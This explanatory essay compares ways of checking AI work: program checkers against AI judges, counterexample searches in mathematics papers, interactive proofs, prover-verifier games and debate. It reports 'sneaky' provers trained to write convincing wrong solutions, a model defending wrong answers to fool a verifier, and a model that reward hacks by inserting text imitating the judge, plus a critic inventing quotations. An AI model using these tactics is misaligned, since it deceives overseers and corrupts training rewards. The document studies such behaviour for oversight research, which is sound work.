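Evaluators face the same choice between looking and measuring when AI agents operate ordinary computer programs. A judge can decide from screenshots whether an agent completed a task, or a script can read the result from the saved file or the application's memory.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with checking programs on 120 tasks that people had also judged. The AI judge read a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, looked at the screenshots most likely to contain evidence, and could ask for more. The programs queried the applications directly. For each task, both used the same checklist. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the AI judge matched it on 95.

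The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the AI judge agreed with them 92.2% of the time. Tasks in the full benchmark have about seven items on average, and one wrong item can change the verdict on the whole task. Many of the mistakes the judge missed were tiny on screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost the same but produces a different file.

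The checking programs, which AI agents had written, were less accurate at first. Their verdicts matched people's on only 85% of tasks, not far above the AI judge's 79%. Wei and colleagues found the faults by running 450 easy tasks and looking for disagreements between the programs and an AI evaluator. The checker was at fault in 76 cases, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. An AI judge can therefore help to find errors in checking programs even when it is too unreliable to give the final verdict.

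The comparison also favours programs somewhat, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that programs could not fully check. One difficulty was checking whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the intended boxes, which is easier to do from a picture.

Some serious faults in engineering files don't show in the picture. Civil engineering drawings put each line on a named layer, such as reinforcement or structural outline, so that an engineer can select or change everything of one kind at once. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows three versions of a drawing that print identically: one with the correct layers, one with everything on a single layer, and one with the reinforcement and outline layers swapped. A judge that sees only the print cannot tell which file is right.

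AI models often produce files with lines on the wrong layers. The best model scored above 90% both on questions about printed drawings and on rebuilding a single page as an editable file, but only 60% on putting lines on the right layers. Zheng and colleagues score the files with a program that compares them with the designers' originals. Before using the program, they tested it by planting ten kinds of faults in 232 correct files. Every error in content lowered the score, while a harmless 3 mm shift of the whole page barely changed it.

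### What measurements leave out

An exact measurement checks only the property that someone chose to measure. Suppose the hole in the example block goes all the way through but is 10 mm off centre. The block's overall size, volume, surface area and number of openings would all be correct. It would even pass Xie and Ju's strict check, because that check compares the centre of the bounding box, which doesn't move when the hole does. Measuring the hole's position would catch the error, but only if the request specified where the hole should go.

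This is the same weakness that lets a program with a weak formal specification pass verification. Pictures partly guard against it, because a person or a model looking at the block may notice an oddly placed hole without a rule for it. That is probably also why Barkley and colleagues' judge did so much worse without views.

The request itself can be wrong. If it asks for a 10 mm hole but the block has to take a 10 mm bolt, a part that matches the request exactly will be too tight for the bolt. Neither the kernel nor a judge that compares the part with the request would detect this error, because finding it requires knowing about the bolt.

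Other properties don't show up in the finished shape. Dong and colleagues point out that their checks cover the assembled object but not how it is assembled. Every joint can have the right clearance even if one component blocks the only path for inserting another. Nobody has built their reference designs, either. Whether a part can carry its load depends on the materials and forces as well as the geometry.

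Measurements can also lead to false rejections. When Xie and Ju converted existing designs into a new format, two geometry kernels counted different numbers of bodies in 8% of them. Nearly all of those designs still matched in size, position and volume. One kernel counted two touching bodies as one solid where the other counted two, so a checker that required equal counts would have rejected many good conversions.

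## Asking for evidence that is easier to check than the work

One measurement, such as the depth of a hole that should go all the way through, can be enough to reject a part but can't show that the whole part is right.

Proofs have the same asymmetry. A certificate is a short piece of evidence that takes far less effort to check than the whole work. A single counterexample is a certificate that a claim about all graphs is false. The four-vertex graph in the first section refutes the false theorem about connected graphs, and a reader can check it in seconds without trusting the verifier that found it. A verifier that accepts a proof usually can't provide such evidence. It may have found no errors because the proof is sound or because it missed them.

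Some acceptances have certificates. A claim that something exists can come with the thing itself, such as the factors of a large number, and a machine-checked formal proof is also a certificate. A rejection may have no certificate when the proof is flawed but the theorem is true, because the theorem then has no counterexample. One of the proof's intermediate claims may be false and have a counterexample, but if the proof only omits an argument, the verifier can only point to the gap.

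### Searching published mathematics for errors

Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich described a large search for counterexamples in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a site where mathematicians post work before peer review, and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity, but Gehrunger doesn't say whether people or a model did this. The table gives percentages of papers.

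| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7 | 60.6 |
| Edge: the intention is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9 | 21.9 |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5 | 16.1 |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9 | 1.5 |

Major errors appeared in 39 papers in the earlier group and 2 in the later one. If the rate had stayed the same, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing two or fewer in the later group, so the drop is probably real.

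The cause is less clear. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. We can't tell from these figures whether the papers had fewer errors or the model missed more of them.

In a much smaller test, described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in fields he knows. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. Some of the flags were counterexamples to stated theorems. Another concerned a 2023 paper he co-wrote, in which a proof described certain mathematical objects incorrectly, although the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had found the same mistake a few months earlier.

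Castillo-Ramirez thinks the main advantage of a flag is that it takes little work to check. He can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals run an AI check on submissions and ask referees to examine any concrete objections.

Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but the sample is too small to estimate the checker's accuracy precisely. A checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about 5% of the time.

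Neither sample shows how many errors the AI missed, as Castillo-Ramirez says of his own. The larger search, in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples, would also miss any broken proof of a true theorem. To measure missed errors, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. In such a test by Barkallah and colleagues, a much weaker model missed roughly 40% of the errors.

### Random questions for a stronger prover

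A verifier can have more reason to accept a claim than its failure to find an error if it asks questions whose answers would probably expose a false claim. Computer scientists have studied this idea, called interactive proof, since the 1980s. In these proofs, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with an untrusted prover whose power may be unlimited.

In a standard example, the prover claims that two graphs differ in structure, so that no renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. Trying every renaming would take far too long for large graphs. The verifier does this instead:

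1. It secretly picks one of the two graphs at random and shuffles the names of its vertices.
2. It shows the shuffled graph to the prover and asks which of the two it came from.
3. It rejects the claim if the prover answers wrongly, and otherwise repeats the test with a new random choice.

If the two graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so any prover has to guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 straight rounds is less than one in a million. Just by shuffling names, the verifier gets strong evidence for a claim it could not have checked alone.

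An interactive proof needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small probability.

In an interactive proof, the verifier must usually accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 when the prover is honest (completeness), and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does (soundness). Repeating the check brings these probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as desired. Completeness is similar to a high true positive rate (TPR) and soundness to a high true negative rate (TNR). But a measured TNR is an average over the flawed candidates in one test set, whereas soundness covers every false claim and every prover strategy, including those designed to deceive. Freivalds' test for matrix products gives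 the same kind of guarantee.

### Why the guarantee rarely covers ordinary proofs

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the example of a conference schedule. A program or a model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser checks requirements picked at random from a complete list, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. With J requirements and at least one conflict, a faulty schedule passes k checks with probability at most

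(1 − 1/J)^k

If J is 100, it takes 299 random checks to bring this below 5%, so the organiser would do better to go through the whole list once. Random questions save work only when a false claim fails a large share of them, as in the graph example, where it fails half. A long proof with one bad step is more like the schedule, because few of the possible checks would reveal the error.

False alarms also add up, as they do when a verifier checks a proof step by step. If the organiser wrongly marks 1% of met requirements as unmet, they would reject a good schedule with 299 requirements about 95% of the time.

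When one language model questions another about an ordinary written proof, most of the conditions for soundness do not hold. Without a complete list of what the proof needs, nobody knows the chance that a given question will expose a flaw. The verifier may carry out a check wrongly or make the same mistake as the prover. It also chooses its questions in response to the prover's answers, so the prover can steer it away from the weak step. Completeness is also in doubt, because a model may fail to support a true claim.

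The same paper reports tests in which one model, the verifier, questioned another, the prover, and could accept, reject or challenge its answer. The tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
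|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its acceptance was worthless as evidence.

In another test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was given the correct answer but had to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, compared with 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. The honest mistakes were probably on questions that were also hard for Haiku, while the deliberate ones included easy questions. If so, a verifier that resists deliberate deception in such a test may still be poor at catching honest mistakes.

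### Training a model to write checkable solutions

If a verifier can't follow a solution, another option is to train the generator to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Their method trains a small verifier and a much larger prover in rounds:

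1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions by provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. As the "helpful" prover it has to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and as the "sneaky" prover it has to write convincing wrong ones.
3. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training set for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state.

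The version that worked best used this reward for the prover:

R = a × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. The factor a is +1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. A solution that is less convincing than average therefore earns −1 even if it fits the role.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors that the verifier would accept. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured in training computation, no attack after the first round succeeded within the time allowed. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and one a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made the training unstable.

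Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get correct answers, the judges became slower and less accurate as training went on, and the solutions it wrote late in training were largely unintelligible. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that the method also trains a better deceiver, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed.

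The clearer prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. To reduce this loss, Kim and Lee train one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's final answer.

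On a test of 1,024 school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the older method reached 22.3%, but they acknowledge part of the gap may be because its prover had to write without reasoning first. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. Their method compares only final answers, so a translation can give a different argument from the solver's, as can happen when a model translates a written proof into Lean.

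Both studies trained models on problems with known answers. The hope is that models that learn to write clearly on these easier problems will also do so on research mathematics or new designs, but neither study tested this.

### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Each model has a reason to find the flaw in its opponent's argument and reduce it to a point the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaw alone. Debate can fail when a false argument is so convoluted that even a capable opponent can't identify the wrong step.

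*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a milder form. One model wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. On programming and logic puzzles, debate improved the judge in three of five pairings, compared with hearing only from the solution's author. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct ones. The critic often supplied something close to a certificate, such as an input that made the program fail.

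In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and adding it made the judge less likely to do its own checks. The share of gpt-oss-20b's correct verdicts that included a check of its own fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

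| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Author defends it | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat one-sided advocacy in every row, but much of the gap arose because advocacy made the judges worse. Debate improved on reading the solution alone in just the first pairing. Further rounds of argument added little beyond a single critique, and in the last row the judge did worse with them.

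Elasky and colleagues also suspect that the judges mostly followed the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, but questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. One commenter objected that this is assisted grading rather than debate, because the critic is free to agree.

Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger groups did about 3% worse.

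People seem to gain a little from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts in science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Hearing from a single advocate didn't help. The percentages imply only about 92 judges, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance.

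Debate may be more useful for training than for single verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one Google DeepMind model played both author and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model voted eight times on whether the author's final answer was correct. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share.

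Without a critic, the author learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the known answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which matters more in practice than the higher peak because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

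This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic's texts grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The limit prevents this but leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the author reply helped with this weaker judge, but it did not help in Elasky and colleagues' tests, which involved no training.

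In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on persuading the judge of the true verdict.
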